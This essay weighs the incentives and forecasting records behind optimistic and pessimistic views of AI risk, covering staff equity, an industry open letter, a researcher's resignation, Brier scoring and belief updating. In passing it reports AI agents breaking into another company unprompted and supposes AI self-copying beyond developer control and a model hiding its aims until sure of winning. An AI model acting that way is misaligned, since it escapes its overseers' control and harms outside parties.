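Employees of AI companies receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic has filed confidentially for a stock-market listing that could value it at about $2 trillion, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*. At that value, a 0.001% stake would be worth $20 million. The coding company Cursor is said to have offered one gifted intern a package of the same size, according to Renbarger and Weber's *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (2026).

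An employee cannot enjoy the money if AI kills her, but even that may not make her judge the danger carefully, because her own work hardly changes the risk. Suppose she thinks the industry is running a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that the risk would be 9.999% without her. She would give up millions by resigning, and would reduce the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point. She will probably stay, and she will be more comfortable at work if she comes to think the risk is 1%.

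Many people outside the AI companies also have money at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. A saver with a pension fund may therefore have a reason to hope that the warnings are exaggerated, though a much weaker reason than an employee of those companies has.

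People also want their work to have been worthwhile. Teams tend to put more effort into a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, and software teams seem especially prone to this. An engineer who has spent five years on one method of alignment has a motive to believe that one more year will be enough. She may also overestimate her control over the system. People come to like things they encounter often, so an engineer who talks to a model all day may come to trust it for reasons unrelated to its safety.

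Loyalty to a company can work in the same direction. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said the company sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. An employee who thinks her rivals are reckless can easily conclude that the world is safer if her own company wins. She may be right, but she would be tempted to think the same of whichever company she worked for.

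The wish for cures is harder to recognise as a source of bias because it is so decent. Someone whose father has Alzheimer's disease may want powerful AI soon, and a seventy-year-old who would like to live to a hundred and fifty may too. Many of the people who most fear AI share this wish. They like technology, think a well-aligned superintelligence could end most disease, and would welcome a good argument for building it. They remain worried anyway, which is some evidence that they did not simply believe what they wanted to, at least when they first formed the view.

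### What rewards pessimism

Someone who has warned of catastrophe for years also has something to lose by changing her mind. If she decided the danger was small, she would have to tell her readers she had frightened them for nothing, and many of her friends would think she had lost her nerve or sold out. Some pessimists admit that group loyalty and the wish to be proved right give them reasons to keep believing in doom.

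The belief can also make a person feel important. If the next few years decide whether humanity survives, the few thousand people who understand this are among the most important who have ever lived. This appeals to people who expect to save the world as well as to pessimists. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told WIRED his colleagues at Anthropic, who had stayed to build the technology, called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

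Many organisations that work on AI safety depend on donors who think the danger is serious. In an essay for Undark, a critic predicted that efforts to reduce extinction risk would mostly produce vague papers, workshops, and donations to laboratories willing to speak "the language of longtermism", the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* argues that even well-informed people have incentives to predict doom. A researcher at an AI safety organisation who became an optimist might have to look for another job. But she could probably find one at an AI company, at several times the salary, so money seems a poor explanation of why technically skilled people are pessimistic.

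Self-interest better explains the views of writers, artists and academics whose work AI threatens to replace. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, members of a Boston University research group who disagree with one another about AI, think many of these critics reason badly because they feel a strong need to condemn the technology. Critics can borrow arguments from other intellectuals, who gain attention by supplying them. In some circles, opposing AI has also become a sign of moral seriousness, and anyone who breaks with the consensus can expect a pile-on.

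Kumar and colleagues say that none of this refutes the critics, and then answer them. For example, they compare the carbon dioxide from a year of heavy chatbot use, about 11 kilograms, with the average American's yearly total of 14 tonnes.

But the critics they describe mostly argue that AI is unreliable, wasteful and built on stolen work. Few of these arguments support pessimism in the sense of expecting a catastrophe. An illustrator who wants to believe that AI is useless has a motive to dismiss both superintelligence and the danger of extinction as hype. So before using someone's interest to explain her belief, it is worth checking that the interest favours that belief.

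One could argue that people have stronger motives for optimism overall, since there is more money on that side and even pessimists would like AI to cure diseases, or that neither side has a special reason to deceive itself, since the possible benefits and harms are both enormous. This can't be settled for everyone at once, but it is easier to ask what a particular speaker would lose, in money or friends, by changing her mind.

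### Who ends up working where

People's beliefs also affect where they choose to work. Suppose a field has 500 researchers who are hopeful about AI and 500 who are worried, and 80% of the hopeful ones join companies while 80% of the worried ones join safety groups. The companies will then have 400 hopeful researchers and 100 worried ones, and the safety groups will have the reverse. Surveys would find 80% optimism at the companies and 20% at the safety groups, even though the field is evenly divided and nobody has changed their mind or been dishonest. After a few years, people who hear mostly agreement may also become more confident in their views.

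Real workplaces are more mixed, because worried people also choose between companies. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because it had a better reputation for safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. If many others did the same, more of Anthropic's staff would be worried, even without seeing anything alarming there.

Selection also affects who acts first. Suppose ten companies honestly estimate the risk of a new training method, and their estimates differ only by chance. The company with the lowest estimate will probably go ahead first, so the world will run a risk that most of the ten thought too high. The same problem, sometimes called the unilateralist's curse, can also lead to too much caution. If any one of ten governments could stop the method everywhere, the government with the highest estimate of the risk would decide, and everyone might lose a useful technology.

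### A letter that cost little to sign

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, employees of rival AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

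The letter is less clearly a statement against interest than it first appears. Investors value these companies for their rapid progress, and Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors the industry, told Nolan that such agreement between bitter rivals was a warning people ought to heed. But the letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her employer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

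A slowdown that bound every company might even suit the leading ones, because none would have to fear being overtaken by a rival. Endorsing the letter may also have helped the companies keep their staff. Coxon, who had signed it, later claimed that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus (NDTV, *I Like Money, Bro*).

Signing may have been risky for some people. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day it appeared and found 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 had withheld their names. Some of those 267 presumably expected trouble if they signed openly, but they avoided most of it by staying anonymous, so their signatures are not a clear case of a warning given at personal risk.

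Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn's staff figures, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Anthropic's staff may know something that the others don't, but worried people may also have been more likely to join Anthropic, and it is easier to sign after one's chief executive has done so. Not signing doesn't necessarily mean that the other 96% of employees rejected the letter, since many work in jobs such as sales and some may not have heard of it yet.

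The letter's wording also makes it hard to infer what the signatories believe. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, praises it for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed and wrote of a "deadly race" in which survival requires slowing down. His colleague Vie McCoy also signed, though she is against stopping and expects "a thousand beautiful futures" with many superintelligences. Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, its engineers would not begin a joint statement by promising better commutes.

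The letter is good evidence that many insiders think AI may soon automate much of AI research, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. It is much weaker evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Even someone who put the risk at 2% could sensibly want a way to slow AI development as a precaution.

### One resignation

Coxon's warning looks more like the one in the invented example. On 8 September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because both companies were "gambling with our lives". He had worked at Anthropic for four months. He told Mills that employees had to stay for six months before their first shares became theirs to keep, so he left with none. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

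Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. At a public event, Robert Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, asked him why he didn't give them up, since this would help his credibility. Coxon replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money", NDTV reports. Keeping the shares may count against his moral consistency, but it hardly suggests that he made up the danger, since he loses money if his warning damages OpenAI.

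His announcement also drew more than 115 million views, and that attention could have been a motive. But he could not have counted on it, because earlier warnings had reached far fewer people. According to Fortune (2026), Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. The next researcher to resign with a warning will know that it can make her famous, and a listener should allow for that even if she gives up just as much money.

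It is harder to judge how much Coxon knew that outsiders did not. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared the race would lead it to cut corners. He has also said current models pose no risk of extinction. So his forecast of catastrophe rests largely on reasoning about future systems, much of which outsiders can examine.

He is a better witness to what people inside the companies believe. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in public but express fear privately, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic as its head of alignment research, publicly agreed that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that the company was trying its best but did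 not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. That is awkward for someone in his position to admit, so it is hard to dismiss the fear as an act, though colleagues may have persuaded one another to be afraid.

The number of possible witnesses also matters. The 86% in the invented example assumed one insider whom the listener had picked in advance. Suppose instead that there are twenty such insiders, who decide independently, and the listener hears only that at least one has given a warning. This would happen almost every time if the danger were real, but also 64% of the time if it were not (1 − 0.95²⁰). The listener's confidence that the danger is real should therefore rise from 50% to only 61%. The leading companies employ thousands of people, so a single resignation is weak evidence. Several resignations are stronger evidence, but it also matters how many people with the same knowledge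 stayed and why.

Coxon now says he isn't sure he was right to leave, and that he might have done more good by staying to work on safety. He has also said he might go back. He can have these doubts and still believe in the danger, so employees who keep their jobs may be just as worried as he is. Staying is therefore a poor sign of optimism.

### Alarm as advertising

The value of a company head's warning depends on the assumption that it hurts his business, but many critics think it helps. According to Prospect, those who promote AI and those who predict doom are less different than they seem, because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. The essay in Undark calls doomsaying "great marketing". Customers may infer that a machine powerful enough to end the world can also write their company's software.

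Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the public with possible future dangers. Jack Stilgoe of University College London worries that governments will then regulate "a future fantasy" and neglect the technology that already exists.

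One reply to the claim that AI companies invented the warnings for publicity is that the warnings are older than the companies. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the fears go back decades and that the claim is "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that executives' motives don't affect how smart machines would behave. Both points are correct, but a company can still use an old and sincere fear to sell its products.

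Another reply is that if fear sold AI, every company would try to spread it, but Meta's leaders spent years dismissing talk of extinction. This is some evidence against the marketing theory, though companies may have different customers. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, so it could profit from alarm that would only embarrass Meta.

The effect on share sales is also mixed. Shortly after Coxon resigned, Altman said it would be unwise for OpenAI to list its shares in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. An advertising campaign would be unlikely to have that effect. But Globes notes that OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway, and that Anthropic was still going ahead with its listing.

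Alarm probably both helps and hurts these companies, in proportions that nobody has measured. If so, the invented 75% for a company head who declines to call the odds good is too high. Suppose he would speak of extinction 60% of the time when the danger is real and 50% when it is not. His warning should then move the listener only from 50% to 55%, about as little as his optimism did. Someone who dismisses the companies' warnings as advertising should dismiss their promises of cures too, because those also help to sell the product.

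The marketing theory is much less convincing for Coxon, who gave up his stake in Anthropic, or for researchers who never had a stake in any AI company. But the linguist Emily Bender has a different complaint, about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. She says journalists believe almost anything people in the industry tell them, and either ignore its critics or put them in a "sceptics box". If she is right, the public hears from people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world, but seldom from people who expect neither. A reader who averaged the opinions she heard would then overestimate how powerful AI is likely to become, even if no one had lied to her.

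Bender recommends listening to many more kinds of expert, and a listener would have to allow for their interests too. Kumar and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. Taxi drivers wanted Uber to fail, but they also knew things about carrying passengers that Uber's investors did not.

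## Checking the record of earlier forecasts

A listener who can't tell how much an expert's interests bias her judgement can check her earlier forecasts. An expert who owns shares in an AI company but has usually been right deserves more trust than one with no financial stake who has usually been wrong. But the forecasts must be precise enough to be proved wrong, and there must be enough of them to rule out luck.

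Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For each event, one takes the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster makes predictions about ten events, and six of them happen:

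- If she gave all ten a 90% chance, she scores (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33.
- If she gave all ten a 60% chance, she scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24.
- If she gave 90% to the six that happened and 10% to the other four, she scores 0.01.

If 60% of the events a forecaster is asked about happen, and she gives every one a 90% chance, she does worse than someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. Saying 60% each time would make her perfectly calibrated but hardly better than that person, because she can't tell which events will happen.

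Ten forecasts are enough to reveal severe overconfidence. If a forecaster correctly gives ten independent events a 90% chance each, six or fewer will happen only about 1% of the time. Eight or fewer will happen 26% of the time, so a forecaster with eight hits may just have been unlucky. But forecasts about AI are seldom independent, because one breakthrough can make a whole set of them wrong at once.

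A good record on one kind of question is also a poor guide to accuracy on another. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reviewed research on when experts judge well and found that quick feedback was among the most important conditions. Weather forecasters get feedback every day, while people who predict when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades.

### Fast is not the same as good

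Someone can be optimistic about how fast AI will advance and pessimistic about how it will turn out, like a person who expects superintelligence in three years and thinks it will kill everyone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is closer to the reverse. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he ridicules forecasts of AGI within two or three years. He also wants far more work on safety, because even ten or twenty years is "not a lot".

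We could learn whether Marcus is right about speed without learning whether AI is safe or deadly. Nearly all the forecasts that anyone can score so far are about speed, so they are mainly useful for judging arguments that depend on it, such as the claim that people will have plenty of time to solve alignment.

### Dartmouth and Herbert Simon

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth project, usually the first example given of foolish hope in AI, was more careful than its reputation. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) didn't define the "significant advance" they hoped for, or promise a thinking machine by the end of the summer. They did say that the main obstacle was people's inability to write the right programs, and that computers' lack of capacity mattered less. This now looks badly mistaken, since modern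 AI uses enormously more computing power.

John McCarthy, who had the idea for the project, recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the organisers asked for $15,000 and received $7,500. Most participants came for short periods that did not all overlap, and there was "no real joint work". He thought the meeting's direct scientific results were meagre, but that it had given the field its name and a clear goal. The proposal's wording is loose enough that one could score it as a failure for that summer or as the start of something that eventually succeeded.

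Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, made a forecast that was easier to check when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, but Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, traces it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and Simon was wrong by decades either way.

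Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. But Simon's argument was about comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. People could therefore keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them. Simon's technical forecast was as bold as the famous sentence sounds, and it was wrong, although his economic forecast was milder than that sentence suggests.

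Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997, forty years later. In an email discussion the following year (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was evidently judging them by whether the event happened at all, while his critics were judging them by the date. A forecaster who marks her own work can nearly always find a standard that she meets, so she should agree on the standard beforehand.

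Famous forecasts are also a biased sample of what people believed. People often repeat Marvin Minsky's supposed statement to *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine would match an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found plain errors throughout the article, including a wrong first name for Alan Turing. Claude Shannon, a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, said in the early 1960s that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, while 42% thought they would take more than fifty. The founders' optimism was real, but the whole field didn't share it, so a reader who knows only the famous quotations will think experts were more foolish than they were.

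### Naming a program after a hope

Some of the early optimism came from the words researchers used for their own programs. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called this habit "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a word-pattern-matching procedure UNDERSTAND sees a program that understands whenever she reads her code, although she has shown only that it matches patterns. McDermott, who admitted to making such mistakes himself, suggested giving the procedure a meaningless name such as G0034, so that the programmer would have to convince people it had something to do with understanding.

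Wishful mnemonics make wishful thinking hard to notice because people accept the hopeful conclusion along with the label, without deciding to and before anyone has examined the evidence. People who say that a model "reasons" or that a company has "aligned" it can make the same mistake. So can pessimists, when they say that a model is "scheming" because it produced a false answer in a test. In each case, it helps to describe what the system did without using the word, and then check how much of the conclusion that description supports.

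In 1984, when AI was booming commercially, McDermott again worried about excessive hope, and he chaired a panel of senior researchers who warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding. According to Muehlhauser, older researchers had by then learned from the failed forecasts of the 1960s and were cautioning younger colleagues. In this respect, the field did acquire the kind of veterans Yudkowsky describes in his life-cycle argument.

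### The lifetime test

If people believe what they want to believe about AI, we might expect them to predict that it will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, proposed this as the "Maes-Garreau law". The idea came from Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had collected public predictions of when people would copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates reportedly matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

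Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on a database of 257 published predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of these. Only 12 of the 55 dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

That 22% is roughly what one might see if the forecasters' dates were unrelated to when they expected to die. For example, if a 50-year-old forecaster who expects to live to 80 picked a date at random from the next sixty years, it would have a 17% chance (10 ÷ 60) of falling within five years of her expected death. The right comparison depends on the forecasters' ages.

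AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a second test on a later version of the data. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted that AI would arrive in that year of their life, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a seventy-year-old a wait of ten. Age and predicted wait would then have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

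These tests rule out one crude form of wishful thinking but would miss others. A thirty-year-old who longs to see superintelligence can predict it in twenty years and pass both. Human-level AI would not necessarily keep anyone alive, so the wish to survive may affect forecasts of life-extending inventions more. The tests also measure how soon people expect AI, whereas the dispute is mostly about whether it will turn out well. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. That would be more informative, although some other belief could lead people to both conclusions.

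About a third of the predicted dates in the database did fall between 16 and 25 years ahead, and 15 older predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called twenty years the "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change. A change that far ahead is near enough to seem important, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check the prediction. The pattern could reflect a wish to get attention and avoid being proved wrong, rather than a wish for AI.

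Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and many people repeated this. Four years later, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that it rested on a misread column in a spreadsheet. The column apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and some of the same people appeared on both sides of the line. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again:

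| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So the groups did differ, and people who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic about how soon it would arrive. They may know more, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose that work. The error does not affect the lifetime test, which didn't use the column. A more serious weakness is that, according to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the forecasts came from early AI scientists, one close-knit circle of futurists and a single series of interviews.

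### Yudkowsky's first view of superintelligence

Yudkowsky is the best documented case of someone who came to regard his own hope as immature. In the autumn of 2008, he published a series of autobiographical posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, including "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". As a teenager in the 1990s, he had wanted people to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He thought that what is right is a fact, which a superintelligence would discover and act on. He also thought that if nothing was right or wrong, nobody had anything to lose.

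He helped to found an institute in 2000 to pursue this aim. Around that time he began to work on how to give an AI a morality, but only as a contingency plan in case his theory was wrong, which he did not yet admit. He later concluded that an AI could be extremely intelligent and care nothing for people, and that he might have destroyed the world if he had been able to build the machine he first wanted. In "Beyond the Reach of God" he says that he used to feel as though human extinction was not allowed. He describes a thought experiment he invented "to smash my own optimism", in which a universe runs on fixed mathematical rules and no one steps in when they lead to something terrible.

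This closely fits the usual description of wishful thinking. Yudkowsky had an argument that supported what he already wanted to do, and he had not examined its weakest step, the inference from intelligence to goodness. When he began to doubt the argument, he first added a safeguard that let him keep the conclusion. He explains persuasively how a clever person can do this for years.

But Yudkowsky's later view could be mistaken too, since a person can replace one badly founded belief with another. No forecast about superintelligence had failed in the meantime. He changed his mind because of arguments, which have to be judged on their merits. He also wrote the posts after he had rejected the views they describe. The convert to scepticism on The Deep Dish went in the other direction and presumably also thinks he has grown wiser. An optimist such as Amodei, who does not assume that intelligence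 brings goodness, has no reason to see himself in the teenage Yudkowsky.

### Recent forecasts about ability

Pinker's doubts about AI are hard to score because he did not attach probabilities or dates to them. The fullest account of them comes from his opponent, Alexander, who traces them to 2019, when OpenAI's newest language model was GPT-2. In 2022, models still made mistakes when asked how many trophies were on a table after someone added a third to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes and says Pinker guessed that they would not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the same exchange, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022) that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

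In 2023 Pinker noted that a model could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. GPT-4 could count the trophies, and later models have solved problems that defeat most mathematicians. Alexander was right about the direction of progress and Pinker was wrong. That weakens any reassurance based on AI staying stupid, but not Pinker's separate objection that intelligence need not come with a wish to dominate.

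Panels of forecasters who gave probabilities made the same mistake. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3% and the AI experts 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025, which gives the groups Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 on this question, where 1 is the worst possible. When the institute reviewed the short-term forecasts, it found no clear relation between how accurate people had been and how much they feared extinction, so short-term accuracy apparently gave little indication of who was right about extinction.

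Some people who worry about AI have expected faster progress than occurred. The scenario "AI 2027" describes superintelligence arriving in 2027. Early in 2026, its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as they had described. They deserve credit for checking, though they chose how to grade themselves. They had also said in a footnote that 2027 was only their most likely single year, and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, readers who remember only the title may count the forecast as a failure, even though its authors thought a later arrival fairly probable.

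Marcus goes further and endorses a remark by another critic, Casey Mock, that the pessimists' forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". But his main example is one post by the physicist Max Tegmark, which he picked because he found it absurd, and nobody can work out a success rate from one post chosen that way. In the summer of 2025 Marcus drafted his own list of what language models could not do, and wrote that he was hard-pressed to find any field in which they acted without human intervention. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone telling them to. He also wrote that it "beggars belief" that all the problems on his list would be solved within 24 to 36 months. That forecast stays open until the summer of 2028, and it was fairly safe, since a single unsolved problem would make it correct.

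### Catastrophes that did not arrive

Over the longer record, predictions of technological doom have fared badly. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) reviews a century of them. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, a terrible toll but about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War, which soldiers fought with pikes and muskets. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry would run out of raw materials and poison the world. Food and metals have since become more abundant.

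Landau-Taylor thinks these fears follow a pattern. Careful thinkers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Others then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and journalists and novelists drop the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest. The careful thinkers never have to admit a mistake, because they only said that it could happen. He adds that Yudkowsky avoids giving dates for the arrival of superhuman AI, so nobody can score his timing.

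The pattern is a good reason to distrust a predicted date for disaster that comes without a full argument. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to go well, partly because people may have prevented some of the earlier disasters by taking the warnings seriously. By Landau-Taylor's own account, most wealthy countries made factories filter and treat their waste in the 1970s. Other forecasts were conditional. No large nuclear war has taken place, so nobody has seen what one would do to the climate, and the models that predict a nuclear winter remain in dispute.

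Surviving several dangers is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose six technologies each had a 10% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all six would be 53% (0.9⁶). If each had only a 1% chance, it would be 94%. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, so our survival only slightly favours the 1% estimate. It is strong evidence against an estimate of 50% for each danger, which would have given us less than a 2% chance of surviving all six. Landau-Taylor agrees that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy keeps growing.

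### Forecasts that someone will be alive to score

As with Hubinger's forecast, people can score a prediction about survival only if humanity survives. If it does, someone who gave humanity a 95% chance of surviving until 2050 will have a Brier score of 0.0025, and someone who gave it 5% will score 0.90 (lower is better). The optimist will therefore have the better score whenever anyone is alive to check, even if her forecast was poorly reasoned and she was only lucky.

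The smaller and nearer events that forecasters need instead are useful for this purpose only if optimists and pessimists give them different probabilities. Some possible examples are:

- Before the end of 2028, an AI system copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps running there for a week without human help.
- Before the end of 2028, outside auditors examine a set of models into which a company has deliberately trained hidden aims, and find at least nine in ten of those aims.
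- In 2031, American regulators approve at least twice as many new medicines as they did in an average year of the early 2020s.

Suppose an optimist gives the first event 10% and a pessimist gives it 50%. If it does not happen, the optimist scores 0.01 and the pessimist 0.25. If it does, the optimist scores 0.81 and the pessimist still scores 0.25. One result means little, but twenty or thirty would give people a fair idea of whose picture of AI was more accurate. The last event on the list tests the hope for cures, which an optimist could be wrong about without anyone dying as a result.

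A pessimist may object that a dangerous AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so there would be few warning signs. If so, she should give the first event a low probability now, rather than say after several quiet years that she expected them. She and the optimist would then agree about that event, and they would need a question that her theory would lead her to answer differently. The auditors' test is better because it checks whether people can find an aim that a model has not yet acted on.

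## Checking how the belief moves when news arrives

Forecasts that could separate optimists from pessimists will take years to come due, but people revise their opinions about AI whenever there is news, and an observer can look at how they do it. Someone who believes a thing for good reasons can say beforehand what would make her more or less confident, and she adjusts her confidence accordingly when the news comes. A wishful thinker tends to find that nearly all news supports her view.

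Rising confidence alone doesn't prove wishful thinking, because the news may have been good. Probability theory provides a more exact standard for the check.

### Today's credence and tomorrow's

A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, with each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. For a single event that may or may not happen:

credence now = P(event) × credence if it happens + P(no event) × credence if it does not

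Suppose a man puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. He knows that the models are improving quickly, and he admits there is an even chance that in two years he will be worried enough to say 25%. His estimate today should equal the average of the estimates he might hold then, weighted by how likely each is. Even if he would otherwise drop to 0%, that average is 12.5%. A critic can therefore point out, without knowing anything about AI, that he should either already be at 12.5% or more, or think it less likely that he will become so worried.

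Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), which he wrote soon after the release of GPT-4. He had noticed that people became more worried each time a better model appeared, even if they had known it was coming. He thinks this happens partly because distant things don't feel real. A young man who volunteers for a war may agree that the trenches will be horrible and still be shocked by them. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve fast, but he still felt a jolt when he tried the new ones.

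He also found the mistake in his own numbers. In 2021 he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI was built (5 ÷ 65). But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards.

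Someone can follow the rule and still predict which way her belief will probably move, though people sometimes think the rule forbids this. Carlsmith gives the example of a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but there is a 1% chance that her confidence will drop to zero, so her expected change is zero. Similarly, an optimist who gives a good outcome a 90% chance should expect a lot of mildly good news and a small chance of very bad news. A run of mildly good news gives her little reason to feel vindicated, because she expected it. The same applies to a pessimist who gives a bad outcome a 90% chance and keeps hearing mildly bad news.

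It can even be reasonable to expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. Katja Grace suggested this example to Carlsmith. A man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill him, so his risk of death is 8%. One mile ahead he will see a sign if there is no waterfall. He should expect to see no sign and raise his estimate to 10%. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is likely but probably survivable may be in the same position, and can expect her worry to grow as superintelligence gets closer. But the man's estimate should rise only to 10%. If it jumps to 50%, he hadn't really believed his earlier figures.

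The rule also limits how far people with extreme views can expect to move. A credence has at most a one in ten chance of ever growing tenfold, since otherwise its expected future value would be higher than its present value. In the 2025 list of p(doom) figures, LeCun's is below 0.01%, so he should think it less than 1% likely that he will ever reach 1%. Yudkowsky's is above 95%, which leaves less than 5% for survival, so he should think it less than 10% likely that he will ever consider the odds even. Each could ask himself whether the next twenty years of evidence are really that unlikely to move him so far.

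All this assumes that a person trusts her later self to judge well. A man who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once he is on the plane, but he shouldn't raise his estimate in advance. An optimist could likewise say that she expects to panic at the next impressive demonstration and that her panic won't be evidence of anything. If so, she should be as suspicious of future calm, because getting used to a system is not evidence that it is safe. Carlsmith points out that people get used to new machines quickly, and that a system that once sounded terrifying can seem harmless when they meet it in their everyday surroundings.

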